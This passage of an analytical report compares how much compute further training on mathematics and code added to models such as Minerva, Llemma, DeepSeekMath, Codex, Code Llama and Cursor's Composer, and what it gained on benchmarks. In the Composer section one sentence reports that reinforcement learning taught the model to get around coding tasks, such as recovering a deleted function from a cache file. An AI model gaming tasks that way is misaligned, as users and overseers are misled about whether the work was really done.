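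Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested a much smaller dataset, using the 7,500 training problems and solutions in MATH for supervised fine-tuning of both 8-billion-parameter models. PaLM's score rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, about a third of the gain that Minerva got from the mathematical text. The fine-tuning processed at most 0.8 billion tokens, or 0.1% of PaLM's pretraining, so it raised the score far more per unit of compute than the mathematical text did. PaLM still fell well short of Minerva's 14.1%, even though the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best test score, which biases the result upward. The same fine-tuning did not help Minerva, whose score fell to about 13%. The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning adds less as the quality and variety of the earlier training data improve.

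### Minerva's compute share

The 2023 survey's figure of roughly 10% for Minerva is for the largest model and is based on hardware time. Counting tokens gives a lower share. The shares below use Davidson and colleagues' figure of 780 billion pretraining tokens for each PaLM model. The operation counts come from the usual formula.

| Model | Further training, tokens | Passes through the mathematical data | Operations | Compute share |
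| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minerva 8B | 164 billion | about 4 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 21% |
| Minerva 62B | 109 billion | about 2.7 | 4.1 × 10²² | 14% |
| Minerva 540B | 26 billion | about 0.6 | 8.4 × 10²² | 3% |

These shares are large compared with others in the survey. Even the run that used only 3% of PaLM 540B's pretraining compute took about twice as much compute as the entire pretraining of PaLM 8B.

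Davidson and colleagues reached 10% by dividing Minerva 540B's chip-hours, about 710,000 (1,024 chips running for 29 days), by the 7.4 million used to pretrain PaLM 540B. A ratio of chip-hours equals a ratio of operations only if both runs use their chips with equal efficiency. Minerva 540B seems to have used its chips inefficiently, since it performed only about 60% as many operations per chip per day as the two smaller Minerva runs. This may be because it processed a quarter as many sequences at a time, which makes it harder to keep so many chips busy.

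The chip count may also be too high. Lewkowycz and colleagues list the hardware as "v4-1024", and in Google's usual naming for this generation, the number refers to processor cores, two per chip. That would mean 512 chips and about 5% of the chip-hours. The 3% figure is right for computation, but the run's share of hardware time is closer to 5 to 10%.

### Minerva's compute-equivalent gain

The best-supported CEG for Minerva is the lower bound of 67 on MATH, where Minerva 8B scored 14.1% and PaLM 540B scored 8.8%. On 5,000 test problems, that difference is much too large to be chance. All the PaLM models were trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and 540 ÷ 8 is about 67. Using the unrounded sizes lowers the ratio to 63, and including the extra 21% of compute used to train Minerva 8B lowers it to 52.

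Davidson and colleagues apply the same argument to OCWCourses, where it is far weaker. Minerva 8B scored 7.7% and PaLM 540B scored 7.1%, which on 272 problems is 21 correct answers against 19. With so few problems, chance could easily produce a gap of two. The two models performed about equally well, which is still impressive for the smaller one, but these results don't show that Minerva 8B was better.

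On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, Minerva 62B scored slightly below PaLM 540B, so its CEG must be below 9, the ratio of their sizes. The survey estimates about 5 for both benchmarks. That estimate does not carry over to the largest model, Minerva 540B. If PaLM's GSM8K score continued to rise with the logarithm of compute as it did between 62 and 540 billion parameters, Minerva 540B's gain of 2.3 points would be worth a CEG of only about 1.2.

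To get an estimate for MATH instead of a lower bound, Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute, and this gave a CEG of 1,700. A line through just the smallest and largest PaLM models shows how such a high number arises:

- PaLM's score rose by 7.3 points, from 1.5% to 8.8%, for 67.5 times as much compute.
- Minerva 8B scored 12.6 points more than PaLM 8B.
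- The CEG is therefore 67.5^(12.6/7.3), or about 1,400.

The same calculation for Minerva 540B, which gained 24.8 points, gives 67.5^(24.8/7.3), or about 1.6 million. If that were true, a general model would need around 4 × 10³⁰ operations to get a third of the MATH problems right.

There are several reasons to doubt these numbers. They extend the line well beyond the data, because no PaLM model scored above 8.8%. PaLM's scores were also rising faster at the top of the range than at the bottom, and fitting the line to only the two largest models reduces the 1,400 to about 900. Finally, PaLM 540B was trained on too little data for its size, only 1.4 tokens per parameter, which probably inflates the lower bound of 67 as well.

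The baseline matters even more. PaLM 540B scored only 8.8% on MATH partly because its training data contained so little properly formatted mathematics, and spending 3% more compute on that kind of text raised its score to 33.6%. A CEG above 67 means that general text was a very inefficient way to learn competition mathematics. A small model with mathematical training still would not match a large one with the same training, since Minerva 8B scored less than half as much as Minerva 540B.

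The survey lists this gain under "data cleaning", but the published scores combine the effects of choosing the subject, preserving the notation and training for longer. Isolating the effect of cleaning would require a second PaLM trained on the same papers and web pages with the formulas stripped out.

### Llemma: an open version

Google did not release Minerva. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, repeated the approach with public data and published the models, data and code. They started from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training its general Llama 2 models on a further 500 billion tokens of code. Their dataset had 55 billion tokens: 29 billion from arXiv papers, 15 billion from mathematical web pages and 11 billion of mathematical code, including formal proofs that a computer can check. They mixed in 5% general text and code.

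The plan was to train the 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but numerical errors ended the run after 42,000 of 48,000 steps, or about 168 billion tokens at 4 million per step. The 34-billion-parameter model trained on about 50 billion. The base models had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, 2 trillion in Llama 2's pretraining and the rest in the code stage, so the further training added about 7% to the smaller model's compute and 2% to the larger one's. On the project's 256 chips, the smaller model took less than four days and the larger one about eight. The larger model needed only 1.4 times as many operations but twice as many chip-hours, which is another reason to be careful with shares based on hardware time.

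| Parameters | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 4.5 → 18.0 | 4.4 → 7.7 | 10.5 → 36.4 | 25.1 → 37.7 |
| 34 billion | 12.2 → 25.0 | 7.0 → 11.8 | 29.6 → 51.5 | 40.5 → 49.0 |

Training on mathematics improved the math scores far more than training on code. Meta's 500 billion tokens of code had raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 1.3 points over Llama 2's and slightly lowered its GSM8K score. Training on a third as many tokens of mathematics added 13.5 points on MATH and 26 on GSM8K.

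Llemma also shows how much the CEG depends on the base model. Llemma 7B beat the larger Code Llama on MATH and GSM8K, which gives a lower bound of about 5, the ratio of their sizes. A straight line through Code Llama's two MATH scores gives a CEG of about 16. The same method gave 1,400 for Minerva 8B, even though it had gained slightly fewer points on MATH than Llemma 7B. The difference comes almost entirely from the slopes of the lines. Code Llama's score rose by 7.7 points when its size grew fivefold, whereas PaLM's size had to grow 67-fold for about the same improvement. Two points are a poor basis for a line in either case, but a CEG in the thousands would be hard to defend as a general property of mathematical training.

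Some of Llemma's improvement must come from learning to finish an answer, which has little to do with mathematical knowledge. On 32 multiple-choice questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, Code Llama 7B scored 9.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Azerbayev and colleagues attribute this largely to solutions that never reached a valid answer. Llemma 7B scored 53.1% on the same questions.

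The gain also shrinks if both models can write and run Python. On MATH, Code Llama 7B then gets 17.2% and Llemma 7B gets 21.5%, so the benefit of the mathematical training falls from 13.5 points to 4.3. Code Llama with Python does nearly as well as Llemma without it. On GSM8K, the benefit falls from 26 points to 13. At least on these tests, continued pretraining helps much less than the main results suggest when the model has a programming tool.

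Llemma's training data is public, so its overlap with test questions was easier to study than Minerva's. Azerbayev and colleagues searched for sequences of 30 consecutive words or symbols that occurred in both the MATH test set and the training data, and found matches for about 7% of the test problems. In a sample of 100 matches with web pages, half of the pages also gave the correct answer, nearly always with a different solution. At equal difficulty, Llemma 34B was no more accurate overall on the matching problems than on the others. Based on the published breakdown, it answered about 60 of the matching problems correctly, so even if it had memorised all 60 answers, excluding them would lower its MATH score by only 1.2 points. The search can't find rephrased problems, so the true overlap is probably larger.

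### DeepSeekMath: more mathematics from the web

Both projects took much of their mathematical text from research papers. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, concluded in *DeepSeekMath* that arXiv papers did little for problem solving and that the open web contained far more useful material than earlier projects had extracted. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and assembled a dataset of 120 billion tokens.

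The researchers first trained a simple classifier to recognize mathematical pages, using 500,000 pages from a collection already used to train Llemma and 500,000 ordinary pages. They then ranked the archive's pages by the classifier's scores and kept the top ones. To find kinds of pages that the classifier had missed, they looked for websites where it had selected more than 10% of the pages, marked by hand which parts of those sites were mathematical, and added the missing pages to the training examples. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages and were finding almost nothing new. They removed any passage that shared a sequence of ten words with a benchmark question or answer. This filter was stricter than the 30-word search for Llemma, but it too would miss paraphrases.

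They compared this dataset with three public ones by continuing to pretrain a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each for 150 billion tokens. The number of passes in the table is the training length divided by the size of the dataset.

| Mathematical data | Tokens | Passes | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile, over 85% arXiv papers | 8.9 billion | about 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
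| OpenWebMath, web pages | 13.6 billion | about 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2, Llemma's data | 51.9 billion | about 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus, web pages | 120.2 billion | about 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

The differences are large for models with the same base and the same amount of training. Training on MathPile barely improved scores on these two tests. Some of the disadvantage of the smaller datasets must come from repetition, because the model went through MathPile about 17 times. But repetition can't explain all of it, because the model trained on DeepSeekMath's data was already ahead after 50 billion tokens, which is about one pass through Llemma's data.

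The poor result for MathPile supports the researchers' view of arXiv papers, but only for a small model trained repeatedly on a small amount of them. Research papers usually leave out the intermediate steps that a school problem requires, which might explain why they help so little here. Nearly half of Minerva's mix was arXiv papers, but Google did not publish a comparison without them, so Minerva's success doesn't show that they helped. The evidence from Llemma is no stronger. Azerbayev and colleagues compared six mixes of papers, web pages and code in short training runs and chose the one with the most web text. However, they judged the mixes by how well the model predicted MATH solutions, and the best and worst differed by less than 1%.

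Shao and colleagues also tested whether training on code first helps a model learn mathematics. After 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 15.3% on MATH, compared with 14.4% when general text replaced the code. The researchers take this as support for training on code first, but a gap of 0.9 points between single runs is only slightly larger than chance would produce. The evidence is stronger when the model can run Python. In that setting, code training alone raised its GSM8K score from 2.7% to 12.4%, while the same amount of general text raised it to 3.3%.

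To build the main model, DeepSeekMath-Base, the team took a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already trained heavily on code and trained it on another 500 billion tokens. The new web data made up 56% of the mix, and the rest was code, general text, arXiv papers and Llemma's mathematical code. DeepSeek had trained the starting model on roughly 4 trillion tokens in two stages, so the further training took about an eighth as much compute as the original training. DeepSeekMath-Base scored 36.2% on MATH and 64.2% on GSM8K.

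Shao and colleagues emphasise that these scores beat those of Minerva 540B, a model 77 times larger. Minerva 540B still scored higher on the other two tests in the earlier tables, with 17.6% against 15.4% on OCWCourses and 63.9% against 56.5% on MMLU-STEM. The saving in compute was also smaller than the difference in size, because DeepSeekMath-Base was trained on several times as many tokens. Its whole training, including that of the model it started from, took about a fourteenth as many operations as Minerva 540B's.

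The side effects of the further training depend on which base model the new model is compared with. The team started from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of the base model's training, when the learning rate had not yet come down.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, checkpoint used | 42.9% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| Base model, finished | 49.1% | 43.2% | 60.4% |
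| DeepSeekMath-Base | 54.9% | 40.9% | 52.6% |

Compared with the checkpoint, mathematical training improved general knowledge by 12 points and left coding unchanged, so Shao and colleagues say it effectively maintained the coding scores. For a user, it is fairer to compare the two finished models. That comparison shows a gain of about 6 points in general knowledge and a loss of 2 to 8 points in coding, even though a fifth of the further training was on code from GitHub. The gain in general knowledge is still notable, but mathematics may not explain all of it, because the training mix included 10% general text and the base model had specialised in code.

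DeepSeekMath's best-known score, 51.7% on MATH, comes from a later version that went through two more stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning on 776,000 math problems with solutions raised the score from 36.2% to 46.8%. This stage used at most about half a billion tokens, a thousandth as many as in the continued pretraining. Reinforcement learning then added about 5 points.

DeepSeek's model gained 10 points from fine-tuning, while Minerva gained nothing. DeepSeek used about a hundred times as many problems, and it commissioned new solutions to the MATH and GSM8K training problems, with steps where the model could use tools. Fine-tuning of this kind partly teaches a model the type of question in the test, so not all of the gain would carry over to other mathematics. Still, the result shows that a much smaller supervised dataset can improve a model even after a large stage of continued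 pretraining.

### Specialist and general models

The value of a specialized model also depends on the general models available, and these improved quickly. Shao and colleagues' comparison includes Mistral 7B, a general model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023.

| Model | Type | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minerva 8B | specialist | 14.1% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
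| Mistral 7B | general | 14.3% | 9.2% | 40.3% | 51.1% |
| Llemma 7B | specialist | 18.1% | 6.3% | 37.4% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base 7B | specialist | 36.2% | 15.4% | 64.2% | 56.5% |

Mistral 7B, a slightly smaller general model released about a year after Minerva, equalled it on MATH and beat it on the other three tests. Llemma 7B came out within weeks of Mistral 7B and beat it only on MATH. DeepSeekMath-Base clearly led on all four tests, but it also had much more mathematical training than Minerva or Llemma.

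Mistral 7B also provides a simple check on Minerva's CEG. If a general model needed 1,400 times PaLM 8B's compute to reach 14% on MATH, a model of Mistral's size would have to train on about 1,300 trillion tokens, but developers use tens of trillions at most. Mistral AI has not published its training data, but the most likely explanation is that general pretraining had come to include more and better-prepared mathematics than PaLM's did. Part of Minerva's gain from a separate training stage came from filling a gap in PaLM's data, which later developers could avoid.

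It is less clear whether a separate stage still adds much to a model that saw plenty of mathematics in pretraining. In all the before-and-after comparisons on MATH above, the base model started at about 12% or less. Barnett found a small transfer gap for mathematics papers, which suggests that the gains should shrink, but that result concerns only prediction. The fine-tuning results are mixed, with no gain for Minerva and a large one for DeepSeekMath. A proper test would start with a general model already strong in mathematics, then train one copy further on mathematical text and another for equally long on the original mix. None of the three projects ran that comparison on a strong base.

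In early 2024, the largest general models were slightly ahead of the best open model specialized in mathematics. On MATH, GPT-4 scored 52.9% and Google's Gemini Ultra 53.2%, while DeepSeekMath reached 51.7% after all its stages of training. The gap was wider on GSM8K, where GPT-4 scored 92.0%, Gemini Ultra 94.4% and DeepSeekMath 88.2%. DeepSeekMath came close with only 7 billion parameters, which makes it cheap to run and possible for anyone to modify. General models have since far exceeded all these scores, so a new specialized model has to compete with a much stronger baseline than the 8.8% on MATH that Minerva 540B started from.

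## Codex and later models trained further on code

Developers of coding models have often used much more compute for further training than Google did for its largest Minerva model. The best-known early example is Codex, which OpenAI made by training models from its GPT-3 family on Python. A separate version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call Codex's training fine-tuning, but it was continued pretraining on a huge body of code and took at least a third as much compute as the original pretraining.

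### Codex's data and results

In May 2020 the researchers collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. They removed duplicates, very large files and files that looked machine-generated, which left 159 GB. They then trained models with 12 million to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this code, probably making about two passes through it.

They also created HumanEval for this project, writing the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published programming exercises. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do. The table shows how many problems each model solved with one attempt per problem.

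| Model | Parameters | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 12 billion | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% |

The largest Codex model solved about 70% of the problems at least once when given 100 attempts at each, but this additional gain came from using more computation to answer, not from further training.

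GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open general models, and about 8% of their training data was code from GitHub. Their scores suggest that GPT's 0% reflects its training data as much as it reflects general pretraining. GPT-Neo solved 6.4% of the problems with less than a quarter as many parameters as the 12-billion-parameter GPT. The 300-million-parameter Codex scored slightly above GPT-J's score (11.6% in the full results, 11.4% in the paper's abstract), but the difference is only two or three problems, so it is safer to say that Codex matched a general model 20 times its size.

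Codex did much worse on APPS, a set of programming competition problems. The 12-billion-parameter model solved 4.1% of the easiest group with one attempt. GPT-Neo solved 3.9% after fine-tuning on the 5,000 training problems in APPS. APPS mostly asks for a complete program that reads input and prints output, whereas Codex had learned from ordinary Python files. The sampling settings also put Codex at some disadvantage. Even so, fine-tuning on a few thousand relevant examples brought a small general model nearly level with a model more than four times larger that had trained on 100 billion tokens of Python.

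### Codex's compute share

Chen and colleagues report that pretraining the 12-billion-parameter GPT took hundreds of petaflop/s-days and that turning it into Codex took "a similar amount of compute". A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. We can check both statements with the usual formula:

- Pretraining on 300 billion tokens, the figure for GPT-3, takes 6 × 12 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ = 2.2 × 10²² operations, or 250 petaflop/s-days.
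- Training on 100 billion tokens of Python takes 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 83 petaflop/s-days.

The first result fits "hundreds". The second is a third of the first, so the two are "similar" only to the nearest order of magnitude, unless OpenAI used more compute than the token count implies. A share of at least a third is far above the 1% that Davidson and colleagues consider a typical upper limit for fine-tuning. Based on the token count, Codex would be almost exactly at the EU's one-third threshold.

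### Where Codex's gain came from

The researchers expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, since the HumanEval problems describe each task in English. Models that started from GPT-3 did learn faster than models trained from scratch, but they ended up no better. The researchers suggest that the Python dataset may have been so large that the starting point no longer affected the final result.

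The formula for effective data transferred also suggests that text pretraining adds little at this scale. For a 12-billion-parameter model and 159 billion characters of Python, the benefit is equivalent to about 13 billion extra characters, or 8% more data. The formula comes from much smaller models and datasets, so the 8% is only a rough estimate.

The rise from 0% to 28.8% is therefore poor evidence that a little extra training can bring out abilities a general model already has. Most of the ability seems to have come from training on Python code, and general pretraining mainly made that training faster. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison in one sentence and give no scores, so a small benefit from pretraining remains possible.

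A baseline of 0% also gives no usable CEG. The calculation needs an estimate of how much compute a plain model would need to reach 28.8%, but GPT models of every size scored close to zero, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate. Comparing a small Codex with a large GPT does not help either. The 12-million-parameter Codex solved 2% of the problems, about three of them, and the 12-billion-parameter GPT solved none, so the CEG would formally be at least 1,000. But any score above zero would beat that GPT, so the result depends only on how small a Codex was trained.

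GPT-J is a better baseline because it could solve some problems. If GPT-J and the 300-million-parameter Codex had similar amounts of pretraining, their near-equal scores would suggest a CEG of around 20. This estimate is still rough because a different group trained GPT-J on different data.

### Codex-S: a smaller step

Much of the Python on GitHub consists of scripts, configuration files and parts of larger programs, which are not much like HumanEval problems. Chen and colleagues therefore trained Codex further on correct standalone functions and called the result Codex-S. They took 10,000 problems from websites for programming competitions and interview practice. They made about 40,000 more by running the automated tests of open-source projects and recording each function's inputs and outputs.

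Codex then attempted every problem 100 times, and the researchers dropped any problem it never solved, since the description might be unclear or the task too hard. They put the remaining problems in HumanEval's format and trained only on the solutions. This supervised fine-tuning used at most about 50,000 examples.

The 12-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%, and the average gain across all sizes was 6.5 points. Training stopped when the loss on held-out problems levelled off, after fewer than 10 billion tokens. It therefore used less than 3.3% of the compute of GPT-3's pretraining, and probably much less. If the examples averaged 300 tokens and the model saw each one ten times, the total would be 150 million tokens, or 0.05%.

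Filtering the problems may have taken as much compute as training on them. With 100 attempts at each of 50,000 problems and perhaps 100 tokens per attempt, Codex would have written 500 million tokens. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so this is equivalent to training on about 170 million tokens. The researchers also repeated the check several times.

A CEG can be estimated for this step because the starting score is well above zero. Codex's score rose by 7.4 points between 2.5 billion and 12 billion parameters, a 4.8-fold increase in compute. At that rate, the 8.9 points that Codex-S added are equivalent to 4.8^(8.9/7.4), or between 6 and 7, times the compute. This estimate compares Codex-S with larger versions of Codex, which were also trained on Python, so it is a harder test than a comparison with plain GPT models. Chen and colleagues describe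 Codex-S as 10 to 100 times more parameter-efficient, but their published single-attempt scores support a figure below 10.

Codex-S is therefore a much better example of a large gain from a small dataset than Codex is. But some of the gain must come from practice with HumanEval's format, and we can't tell how much would carry over to other programming work.

### Code Llama

Meta's Code Llama models, from which Llemma started, allow a better comparison because the general models they were built on could already write some code. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, began with Llama 2, which Meta had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, including 80 billion of code. They trained the three smaller sizes on another 500 billion tokens, a compute share of 25%, and the 70-billion-parameter model on another 1 trillion, or 50%. The mix was 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% general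 text. They then trained Python versions on 100 billion more tokens, which adds 5 percentage points to the share.

The table shows the scores of Llama 2, Code Llama and the Python version, in that order. MBPP is another set of short Python tasks.

| Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 12.2 → 33.5 → 38.4 | 20.8 → 41.4 → 47.6 |
| 13 billion | 20.1 → 36.0 → 43.3 | 27.6 → 47.0 → 49.0 |
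| 34 billion | 22.6 → 48.8 → 53.7 | 33.8 → 55.0 → 56.2 |
| 70 billion | 30.5 → 53.0 → 57.3 | 45.4 → 62.4 → 65.6 |

The smallest Python version beat the largest Llama 2 on both tests, which gives a CEG of at least 10, the ratio of their sizes. Counting the smaller model's extra 30% of compute lowers this to about 8. For the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, a straight line through the smallest and largest Llama 2 models gives a CEG of about 15 on HumanEval and 7 on MBPP. These figures are more believable than Minerva's 1,400 because Llama 2's scores rise steeply with size and the estimates extrapolate little beyond the data.

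Only 4% of the pretraining data for Llama 2, the baseline, was code. Code Llama's further training used about five times as much code as all of Llama 2's pretraining. The further training would have added less to a general model pretrained on more code.

Unlike Codex, Code Llama benefited from its pretrained start. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. Its final loss only matched what Code Llama had reached 240 billion tokens earlier, and the gap was still growing. The outcomes might differ because Llama 2 was pretrained on nearly seven times as many tokens as GPT-3, including 80 billion tokens of code, almost as many as in the whole Codex run. The researchers compared only loss, so the effect on working programs is unknown. The saving of 240 billion tokens is also small next to the 2 trillion used to pretrain Llama 2, although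 Meta had already done that pretraining.

Rozière and colleagues also fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter Python model on a much smaller dataset of 15,000 instructions generated by language models. Its HumanEval score rose from 53.7% to 62.2% and its MBPP score from 56.2% to 61.2%. If each example averages 500 tokens, one pass through the dataset uses less than 0.001% as many tokens as Llama 2's pretraining. As with Codex-S, a tiny final stage of training improved a model that had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code.

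A larger fine-tuning run gave less consistent results. Meta trained the public assistant versions of Code Llama on about 5 billion tokens of general conversations, programming exercises and some earlier data, to make them more helpful and safer as well as better at coding. On HumanEval, the 13-billion-parameter model gained about 7 points, but the 34-billion-parameter model lost 7. The choice of examples evidently mattered more than the number of tokens.

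Specialization also made the models slightly worse in other ways. After the extra Python training, the 34-billion-parameter model did worse on the easiest APPS problems, where understanding a wordy description is often harder than writing the program. Teaching the models to handle long files lowered their MBPP scores by about 2 points on average.

### From code completion to coding agents

Developers now train coding models mainly to work as agents, which search a project's files, edit them and run tests over many steps. The usual benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, in which a model must fix reported problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks. Several developers call the added training stage mid-training. When it starts from a finished base model, it is a form of continued pretraining.

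The Chinese company Alibaba trained its general model, Qwen2.5, on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-Coder on a dataset of more than 5.5 trillion, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). If Qwen2.5-Coder started from the finished Qwen2.5, its further training used about 31% as many tokens as the general training, close to Codex's share. Comparing the two models would understate the value of the code, though, because Qwen2.5's pretraining already included data from the coding model.

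Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token (Qwen, 2026). The team trained the general base model further on "trillions of tokens", including about 600 billion tokens from projects kept whole instead of split into separate files. It then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Trillions" is too vague to calculate the further training's share of compute, but even 2 trillion tokens would be 10% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run.

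To prepare this model's training data, Qwen used a 480-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages as clean, structured text. The compute share doesn't include this rewriting. In a test of this step alone, rewriting raised the score on one Python benchmark from 54% to 63%, and on a benchmark covering several programming languages from 36% to 48%.

### A test with and without extra code training

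Reports on finished models rarely show what the added pretraining contributed, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come afterwards. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested this added stage, called mid-training, by giving a model the same supervised fine-tuning with and without it. The mid-training data was mostly whole projects and records of how programmers had changed them. Another 20% was repeated from the original pretraining, and about 10% was traces (step-by-step records of AI agents at work).

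In an early experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, mid-training took 100 billion tokens. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning.

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without traces | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With traces | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Most of the gain came from the roughly 10 billion tokens of traces. The ordinary programming data added only about a point on the two SWE-bench tests, and the Terminal-Bench score fell, although the researchers warn that this test is noisy. Traces are much closer to the final task than source code is, so a small amount can achieve more.

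In the main experiment, which started from a slightly different version of the model, 100 billion tokens of mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 60.7% to 64.1%, and 500 billion raised it to only 64.5%. The SWE-bench Multilingual score kept improving, from 55.8% to 62.8%. With a 120-billion-parameter model, 280 billion tokens raised the SWE-bench Verified score only from 72.9% to 74.3%, but raised the score on DeepSWE, a harder test with longer tasks, from 11.7% to 15.7%.

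These gains are much smaller than Code Llama's, but they come on top of 100 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, as many as in the whole Codex run. The compute used for mid-training could also go to more fine-tuning instead. Without mid-training, increasing fine-tuning from 33 billion to 100 billion tokens raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 2.6 points. Adding 100 billion tokens of mid-training before the shorter fine-tuning raised it by only 0.8. On SWE-bench Multilingual, mid-training raised the score by 8.2 points, slightly more than the 7.3 from longer fine-tuning.

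Another reason Singhal and colleagues prefer mid-training is that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Their main comparison is between more training and less, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of training rather than its subject.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published unusually specific figures for the compute it used to train another company's model further. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued pretraining the model on mostly code, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

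| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's test | Composer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

Composer 2's largest gain over Kimi K2.5 is on Cursor's own benchmark, which Cursor built from its engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 does in Cursor's software, but only 0.7 points higher than Moonshot's own result for Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained Composer 2 with the tools in its product, so part of the improvement is probably skill with those tools, which is valuable to Cursor's customers but narrower than a general gain in programming ability.

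Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final Composer 2 model came from the base, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The added training would then have taken about three times as much compute as the base. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor put added training at 85% of the total, or 5.7 times the base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Both versions started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, so the added compute nearly doubled if Cursor counted it the same way each time. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6 points higher than Composer 2.

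Neither figure separates continued pretraining from reinforcement learning, so we can't calculate a compute share in the usual sense. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, which suggests that much of the increase went into reinforcement learning. That training also taught the model to get around some tasks instead of solving them, for example by recovering a deleted part of a function from a leftover cache file.

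A smaller experiment suggests that continued pretraining did contribute. Cursor trained three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on code before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. With only three versions of one model, the experiment can show the direction of the effect but not how large it was in Composer 2.

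### Is the added share growing?

| Model | Added training | Base pretraining | Added compute relative to base | Includes reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 100 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | about 33% | no |
| Code Llama, 7 to 34 billion parameters | 500 billion | 2 trillion | 25% | no |
| Code Llama, 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 50% | no |
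| Qwen2.5-Coder | over 5.5 trillion | 18 trillion | about 31% | no |
| Composer 2 | not published | not published | about 300% | yes |
| Composer 2.5 | not published | not published | about 570% | yes |

Continued pretraining has not clearly grown relative to the original pretraining. The number of added tokens grew 55-fold between Codex and Qwen2.5-Coder, but the base models' pretraining grew about as fast. Some recent projects add fewer tokens than Qwen2.5-Coder. Singhal and colleagues cite about 150 billion for Kimi-Dev and about 1.55 trillion for GLM-5, and their own 500 billion would be 2.5% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run. Total added compute, including reinforcement learning, has clearly grown at Cursor, but one company's rounded figures are not enough to show a trend across the field.

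Starting from an open model no longer saves much compute at Cursor's ratios. If the base model accounts for 15% of the total, training an equivalent one as efficiently as Moonshot did would add only about 18% to the compute Cursor used itself. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. A month later, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor also intended this model for work beyond coding.

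## LIMA and the claim that 1,000 examples suffice

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", received a tiny fraction of the added training that Cursor's models did. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from LLaMA 65B, a general model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and used supervised fine-tuning on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges often liked its answers at least as much as those of commercial models, and the researchers concluded that a good base model needs very little fine-tuning. "Alignment" here means making a base model respond like a helpful assistant, which is narrower than its usual meaning in AI safety.

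### The 1,000 examples

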